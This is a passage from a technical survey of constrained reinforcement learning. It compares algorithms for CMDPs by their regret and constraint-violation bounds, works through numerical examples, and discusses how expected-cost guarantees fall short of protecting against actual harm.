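plus a term that does not grow with $K$. The number of actions is missing from this formula, although a lemma in the proof contains a factor of $\sqrt{A}$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, restate the bound as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, which includes the actions but is looser in the number of states.

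To get a sense of scale, take a small problem with $S=N=H=10$ and ignore constants, logarithms and the number of actions. The bound is then $1000\sqrt{K}$:

| Episodes | Bound on total violation | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 |

An episode of ten steps cannot have a constraint cost above 10, so the bound is uninformative for the first 10,000 episodes. After a million episodes, it still allows an agent with a budget of 2 to have averaged a cost of 3 per episode. With four actions, the factor from the lemma would double all these figures. These are upper limits, and an actual agent may do much better. Still, Liu and colleagues argue that violations growing like $\sqrt{K}$ may be unacceptable in applications such as autonomous vehicles and power systems.

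### OptCMDP-bonus: a smaller program with a larger constant

OptCMDP must solve a large linear program before every episode. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the program has about 4,000 variables. OptCMDP-bonus needs only about 400, as many as planning in a known CMDP. It uses the average observed transition probabilities as they are and accounts for their uncertainty by subtracting a larger amount from every cost than OptCMDP does. This amount is called the exploration bonus.

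The term that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ stays the same, but the constant term becomes much larger. In the problem with ten states and four actions, it rises from about 53,000 to 440 million, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The bound then takes about 45 million episodes to drop below the trivial limit of 10 per episode.

This happens because the large bonuses can make estimated costs far too low. In this problem, the estimate for an episode could fall to around −300, although the true cost is between 0 and 10. An algorithm that works backwards through the steps can replace negative values with zero. Efroni and colleagues did not see how to do this within the linear program, and left open whether an efficient method exists.

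### Adjusting a price instead

Even the smaller linear program becomes too expensive when there are very many states. The other two algorithms avoid it by using Lagrange multipliers. For fixed prices $\lambda_i$, the agent minimises

$$V_c(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big( V_{d_i}(\pi) - \alpha_i \big).$$

This is an ordinary MDP, which the agent can solve by working backwards. OptDual-CMDP does so in every episode with optimistic costs and transitions, and then updates each price:

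$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,\big(\tilde V_{d_i}(\pi_k) - \alpha_i\big)\big\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, rises after an episode that appears to exceed the constraint limit and falls after one that appears to stay below it. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) credits Efroni and colleagues with the first online methods of this kind, known as primal-dual methods, to achieve sublinear regret and violation in CMDPs.

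The analysis requires a policy that satisfies the constraints with a safety margin. The agent need not know this policy, but it must know a number $\rho$. This is the policy's extra objective cost compared with the best permitted policy, divided by its safety margin. In the example with a budget of 0.5, always going slow has an objective cost 0.5 higher than the fair coin and stays 0.5 under budget, so $\rho=1$. The ideal Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty per unit over budget, is never higher than $\rho$, because a higher penalty would give this cautious policy a lower penalized cost than the best permitted one. A policy with a high objective cost and a small safety margin gives a large $\rho$ and a weaker bound on regret. The algorithm uses $\rho$ to set its step size, $\eta = \rho/(H\sqrt{IK})$, where $I$ is the number of constraints.

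In the same example, suppose the agent already knows all the costs, so it has nothing left to learn, and runs OptDual-CMDP for 10,000 episodes with $\eta=0.01$. As long as the Lagrange multiplier is below 1, always going fast is best, and each fast episode raises the multiplier by 0.005. It reaches 1 after 200 such episodes. From then on the agent alternates between fast and slow, like the learner in the first section, because working backwards produces a deterministic policy, never the coin flip. By the end, its signed violation is about 100, which equals $\sqrt{K}$, but its positive-part violation is about 2,550.

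OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes the policy more gradually. It estimates the combined cost $Q$ of taking each action and then following the present policy. It then multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\eta' Q}$, where $\eta'$ is another step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This shifts probability towards actions with lower estimated cost, without finding the best policy for the current Lagrange multipliers. The algorithm also caps each multiplier at $\rho$, which keeps the combined costs from growing too large. It takes less computation than OptDual-CMDP, but its bounds are somewhat worse.

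Such a policy can be random yet may still move above and below the limit, as Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

The proofs for both algorithms depend on this averaging. With one constraint, they show that for a suitable fixed price $\lambda$,

$$\text{Reg}(K) + \lambda \Big[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_d(\pi_k) - \alpha\big) \Big]_+$$

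is at most of order $\sqrt{K}$. Setting $\lambda=0$ bounds the regret. Bounding the violation takes more work, because breaking the budget can make the regret negative. Here Efroni and colleagues use the fact that some single policy has the average occupancy measure of all $K$ policies. For that policy, each unit over budget can lower the objective cost by at most the ideal price. If $\lambda$ is higher than this, the savings cannot cancel the violation term, so the total violation must be small too. But the positive part is taken outside the sum, after safe episodes have already offset unsafe ones. The argument therefore controls only signed violation.

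The four algorithms compare as follows, leaving out logarithms and terms that do not grow with $K$:

| Algorithm | Work before each episode | What the bounds cover | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Large linear program | Positive parts | $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$ | $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$ |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Smaller linear program | Positive parts | $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$ | $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$ |
| OptDual-CMDP | Solving an ordinary MDP | Signed sums | $\sqrt{SNH^4K} + \rho\sqrt{IH^2K}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)\sqrt{ISNH^4K}$ |
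| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluating the current policy | Signed sums | $\sqrt{SNH^4K} + (1+I\rho)\sqrt{H^4K}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)\sqrt{ISNH^4K} + I\sqrt{H^4K}$ |

The bounds all grow like $\sqrt{K}$, so they differ mainly in what they cover. The two algorithms that need a linear program have a stronger guarantee than the two that resemble practical methods.

Efroni and colleagues describe the paper as a technical report, with proofs but no experiments. All four algorithms keep separate estimates for every state, action and step, which is feasible only for small, finite problems. This rules out the robots of Tessler and colleagues, whose positions and speeds are continuous. The analysis therefore explains how Lagrangian methods behave in a simple setting but gives no guarantee for the versions used in practice.

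Efroni and colleagues believed that the weaker guarantee was a limitation of the methods and not just of their proofs, because it came from known convergence results for this type of Lagrange multiplier update. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could achieve sublinear bounds on the positive parts, a question that others began to answer in 2023.

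## 2021 to 2026: fewer violations, and what they cost

Between 2023 and 2025, groups in Zurich, Lausanne and Milan answered the open question about Lagrangian methods. Mannor was not a co-author of that work. Other researchers asked whether an agent can avoid violations altogether, and by 2026 they had largely worked out how much regret this adds.

### Stopping the oscillation

In the example with fast and slow and a budget of 0.5, the usual Lagrangian method never settles on the coin flip, because its penalty is proportional to the constraint cost. In 2023, Müller and colleagues changed the shape of the penalty. With one constraint, their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, minimises

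$$V_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\big[\lambda + \eta\,(V_d(\pi)-\alpha)\big]_+^2$$

in each episode, using optimistic estimates. Because of the square, each further unit over budget costs more than the last, so a policy between the two extremes can be the single best one. Suppose the agent already knows all the costs, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 10. In the first episode it goes fast with probability 0.6. The price then rises to 1, and from the second episode on the agent flips a fair coin. Its positive-part violation is 0.1 in total, while the dual method of 2020 reached about 2,550 in 10,000 episodes.

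In an unknown CMDP, OptAug-CMDP keeps both positive-part regret and positive-part violation to order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. But the squared penalty is not a sum over single steps, so the agent can't plan in one backward pass and must solve a series of ordinary MDPs before each episode. Müller and colleagues called this efficient in 2023 but wrote a year later that the method lacks the desired efficiency. The agent must also start by repeating a policy that it knows to be strictly within every budget, by a known margin. With a margin of 1, the formula requires at least 4 million repetitions, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a problem with four actions, ten steps and ten states in which some action can lead to any of the ten states. The 2023 paper therefore describes the open question as only partly settled.

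The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues needs no known safe policy and only has to evaluate the current policy before each episode. It starts from the usual primal-dual scheme, in which the price overshoots. The price keeps rising while the policy is over budget, so it is too high by the time the policy returns to the limit, and the policy then swings to the cautious side. To stop this, the method adds two regularisation terms of strength $\tau$. One favours random policies over deterministic ones. The other pulls the price towards zero, so that the update becomes

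$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ (1-\eta\tau)\lambda + \eta\,(\tilde V_d(\pi_k)-\alpha)\big\},$$

with an upper limit on $\lambda$. The two terms act like friction on a pendulum, making each swing smaller than the last.

The friction also changes where the policy settles. With $\tau=0.1$, the policy in the example ends up going fast about 60% of the time, which is about 0.1 over budget in every episode. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this error but damps the swings more slowly. The best compromise in the proof is $\tau=T^{-1/7}$, which is still 0.14 for a million episodes, and it gives positive-part regret and violation of order $T^{0.93}$. The theorem's settings also depend on the size of the safety margin, so a user who wants the guarantee needs some idea of that size.

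Müller and colleagues compared their method with the two Lagrangian algorithms of 2020 on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps. They made the constraint conflict with the reward because the oscillations occur only when the two conflict. The regularised algorithm settled down, while the older ones kept oscillating. The older algorithms did better on the signed measures. Raising their learning rate made the oscillations faster, and no learning rate made them smaller, which supports the suspicion of Efroni and colleagues that the problem was in the method and not just the proof. These runs used hand-tuned settings. With the settings from the theorem, the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

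*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, by Francesco Emanuele Stradi and colleagues in Milan, reduced the bounds on strong regret and violation to order $\sqrt{T}$ for an efficient method. In each episode, their algorithm, CPD-PO, sets each constraint's Lagrange multiplier to zero if the policy appears to satisfy the constraint and to $(H+1)/\rho$ if it does not, rather than adjusting the multiplier gradually. The safety margin $\rho$ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay under all the budgets at once.

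In the example, $H=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, so the high penalty weight is 4. An episode of going fast has a penalised cost of $0+4\times0.5=2$, going slow costs 1, and the coin flip costs 0.5. Alternating therefore costs 1.5 on average, three times as much as the coin flip. Under the older methods, a cautious episode could offset the next violation. A penalty weight of zero in cautious episodes removes that offset, so an agent can keep its total penalised cost near the optimum only if its positive-part violation is small. Because the weight jumps, CPD-PO uses an existing algorithm designed to learn policies when costs change arbitrarily between episodes.

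Ignoring constants, over a million episodes $T^{0.93}$ is about 380,000, an average of 0.38 per episode, and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, an average of 0.001. Halving the average takes about 20,000 times as many episodes under the first bound and four times as many under the second.

However, CPD-PO requires the value of $\rho$, and if the user overestimates it, the penalty may be too low to deter violations. Zuo and colleagues also point out that the $\sqrt{T}$ results hold for the policies on average, while the 2024 method's individual policies provably approach the optimum. This difference matters to someone who wants to deploy the last policy the agent learned.

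### Zero violation, starting from a safe policy

Total violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ still grows without limit. Liu and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an agent can avoid violations entirely, with high probability, if it starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about constraint costs, so it explores only with policies that would stay within budget even at the highest plausible costs. Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL takes the same approach but needs the transition probabilities in advance, which OptPess-LP does not.

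Suppose going fast has a constraint cost of 0.8, going slow has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.5. The best policy goes fast with probability 0.625. An agent that knows the cost of going slow, but knows only that the cost of going fast is at most 1, will go fast half the time. As it gathers data, its upper bound on the cost of going fast falls towards 0.8, and its probability of going fast rises towards 0.625 without passing it.

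At first, there may be no policy that qualifies, so OptPess-LP repeats the known policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is well under budget. Nearby policies then qualify too, and the agent can begin to explore. Since the best policy may not qualify for a long time, Liu and colleagues add a large bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions, which encourages the agent to try policies near the limit of what it can prove safe. The bonus grows as the gap between the known policy's cost and the budget shrinks. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ divided by that gap.

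Liu and colleagues guarantee less when no safe policy is known. Their second algorithm needs to know only the constraint cost of some strictly safe policy. It tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$. These amounts add up to order $\sqrt{T}$, enough to cancel the accumulated estimation errors, so the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. The total is signed, so later episodes that stay under budget offset earlier violations. The constant can also be large. In the problem with ten states, four actions, ten steps and a margin of 1, the bound allows the worst possible violation in each of the first 40 million episodes, again ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

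Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, found that OptPess-LP was so pessimistic in practice that it used the known policy for long stretches. Their algorithm also plans with the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, which encourages exploration. These probabilities could make an unsafe policy look safe, so the algorithm raises its constraint cost estimates enough to cover the largest error they can cause. The change lowers the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of states. For the ten-state problem, the initial phase with the known policy falls from about 40 million episodes to 4 million.

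In one of their tests, a wireless station streams media to a device. The goal is to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the station's fast service for at most half of the steps on average. DOPE and OptPess-LP both started from a policy that used only a fifth of this allowance, and neither exceeded the limit. DOPE's regret began to level off during the test, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. OptCMDP, the linear-programming method of 2020, learned fastest but violated the constraint substantially.

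### The price of safety

Zuo and colleagues showed in February 2026 that an agent can keep its positive-part violation nearly constant without starting from a safe policy. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines regularisation with a budget that starts out tighter than the real one and loosens over time. In Liu's second algorithm, the total tightening only has to cover the total error. Under the positive-part measure, cautious episodes don't offset violations in other episodes, so FlexDOME's tightening has to cover the error of each episode separately. The proof guarantees only that these errors shrink like $t^{-1/6}$ by episode $t$, so the tightening cannot shrink faster.

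This caution reduces the reward in every episode, and the losses add up to regret of order $T^{5/6}$. For a million episodes that is 100,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. The violation is "near-constant" rather than constant because its bound contains logarithms of $T$. The bound also allows the worst possible violation throughout an initial phase whose length includes a factor of $H^9$, which is a billion for ten-step episodes. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, with 20 states, FlexDOME had almost no violations while two rival methods kept exceeding the limit. But they had multiplied the theoretical tightening by $10^{-5}$ because the full amount was too cautious, so the experiments support the general idea more than the theorem.

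Near-constant violation does not require regret of order $T^{5/6}$. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) lists an earlier algorithm, CV-OPS, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and positive-part violation of order $1/\rho^4$. CV-OPS also needs no known safe policy. However, its regret is signed, and it has no proof that individual policies converge.

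For agents that must stay within budget in every episode, Zuo and Stradi proved in October 2026 how much regret is unavoidable. In their setting the objective costs may change arbitrarily between episodes, while the constraint costs follow a fixed distribution. Let $d$ be the known margin of the starting policy and $\rho$ the largest margin that any policy achieves. When both are at most 1/8 and $T$ is at least $1/(d\rho)$, every such algorithm has some problem on which, with constant probability, its regret is at least of order

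$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

The first term comes from an action that does well on the objective but whose constraint cost may be exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt{T}$ above it. The agent cannot reliably tell which is true within $T$ episodes. To be safe in the second case, it has to choose actions that do worse on the objective with a probability of order $1/(\rho\sqrt{T})$ in every episode. If the first case is true, this unnecessary caution adds $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ to the regret over $T$ episodes.

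The second term comes from the start of learning. Suppose two actions do better on the objective than the starting policy, and one of them is safe with a margin of $\rho$, but the agent does not know which. The starting policy leaves so little room that the agent can try them only with a probability of order $d/\rho$. Each trial yields information of order $\rho^2$, so an episode yields $d\rho$ on average, and the agent needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to learn which action is safe. Until then, it mostly runs the worse starting policy.

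With $\rho=0.1$, $d=0.001$ and a million episodes, each term is 10,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ alone is 1,000. Zuo and Stradi also give an algorithm, MA-OPS, whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It first searches for a policy whose margin is at least $\rho/2$, staying within budget throughout, and then uses that policy as its starting point. If it kept the original policy, the main term of its regret bound would be $\sqrt{T}/d$, or a million in this example.

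| Algorithm | What the agent must know | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP | A strictly safe policy and its margin | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | The size of the safety margin | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ |
| CPD-PO | The size of the safety margin | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| FlexDOME | The size of the safety margin | Near-constant | $T^{5/6}$ |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/d$ |
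| MA-OPS | A strictly safe policy and a limit on its cost | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$ |

The violations in the table are positive-part totals, and the rates omit constants, logarithms and most other factors.

### Expected harm and actual harm

Zero violation in these theorems still means only that the expected cost stays within the limit. If going fast damages a machine, an agent that flips the fair coin in each of 1,000 episodes will damage it about 500 times without violating the constraint.

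MA-OPS relies on this kind of randomness. In each episode it chooses at random between a safe policy and one that may be unsafe, and follows the chosen policy to the end. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the safe policy has a cost of 0.4, and the other could have a cost of 1. The agent may run the risky policy in one episode out of six, because $\tfrac56\times0.4+\tfrac16\times1=0.5$. By the theorem, every episode is safe because the random choice is part of the policy, but the cost may be twice the budget in one episode out of six.

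A limit on expected cost can still express a limit on what happens in individual runs. If a run has a constraint cost of 1 when it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. With a budget of 0.001, an agent could crash about 1,000 times in a million episodes without violating the constraint. Lowering the budget makes learning harder because the safety margin cannot exceed the budget. With a margin of 0.001, $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ is a million after a million episodes, about as much as an agent can lose in that many one-step episodes. With a budget of zero, there is no margin, and none of the guarantees in the table applies.

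Another approach is to limit every step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, by Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), gives each state a cost and a limit, and adds up the excess over the states the agent actually visits. A safe state cannot offset an unsafe one, even within an episode, and a permitted policy must never reach an unsafe state. If a similar rule limited the cost of each step to 0.5 in the example, the agent could never go fast, and its objective cost would be 1 per episode, twice that of the coin flip.

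The agent also has to avoid states from which it can't be sure of staying safe, such as driving too fast towards a wall. Xiong and colleagues find these states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. A state is potentially unsafe if every action in it has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state at the next step. This rule is very strict because a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a certainty. If every action carries some small risk, there may be no policy that satisfies the rule, but the theory assumes that at least one does.

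Xiong and colleagues' agent starts by treating every state and action as safe. It learns which are unsafe by visiting states and observing their costs, so it cannot avoid violations completely. Its total violation after $N$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{SN}$, or about 3,000 for ten states and a million steps, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. If the costs of unsafe states are clearly above the limit, the total stops growing with the number of steps.

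All of these methods need someone to specify the constraint cost, and the agent has to observe it. If a robot's cost signal records collisions but not overheating, a bound on violations does not protect it from overheating. The agent also learns about most dangers by encountering them. Even with a known safe policy, it learns the cost of other actions by trying them, and relies on the safe policy to keep the expected total cost within budget.

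Most of the theorems, like those of 2020, concern small, finite problems. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, from October 2026, is an exception. It achieves $\sqrt{T}$ regret and positive-part violation without a safety margin, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states. The costs and constraints may change arbitrarily between episodes, provided the benchmark policy is safe in every episode. If the benchmark only had to be safe on average, the 2009 impossibility result of Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu would apply. But the costs and transition probabilities must be linear in known features, and the agent must see the complete cost functions after each episode. A robot that learns from camera images with a neural network would not normally meet these conditions.

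A sublinear total is also poorly suited to irreversible harm, because the model assumes that every episode begins again from the starting state, whatever happened in the one before. A robot that breaks in its tenth episode can't run more episodes to improve its average. The bounds also don't require violations to be spread evenly over time. A positive-part total of 1,000 over a million episodes could consist of a violation of 1 in each of the first 1,000 episodes, when the agent has the least data about its environment.
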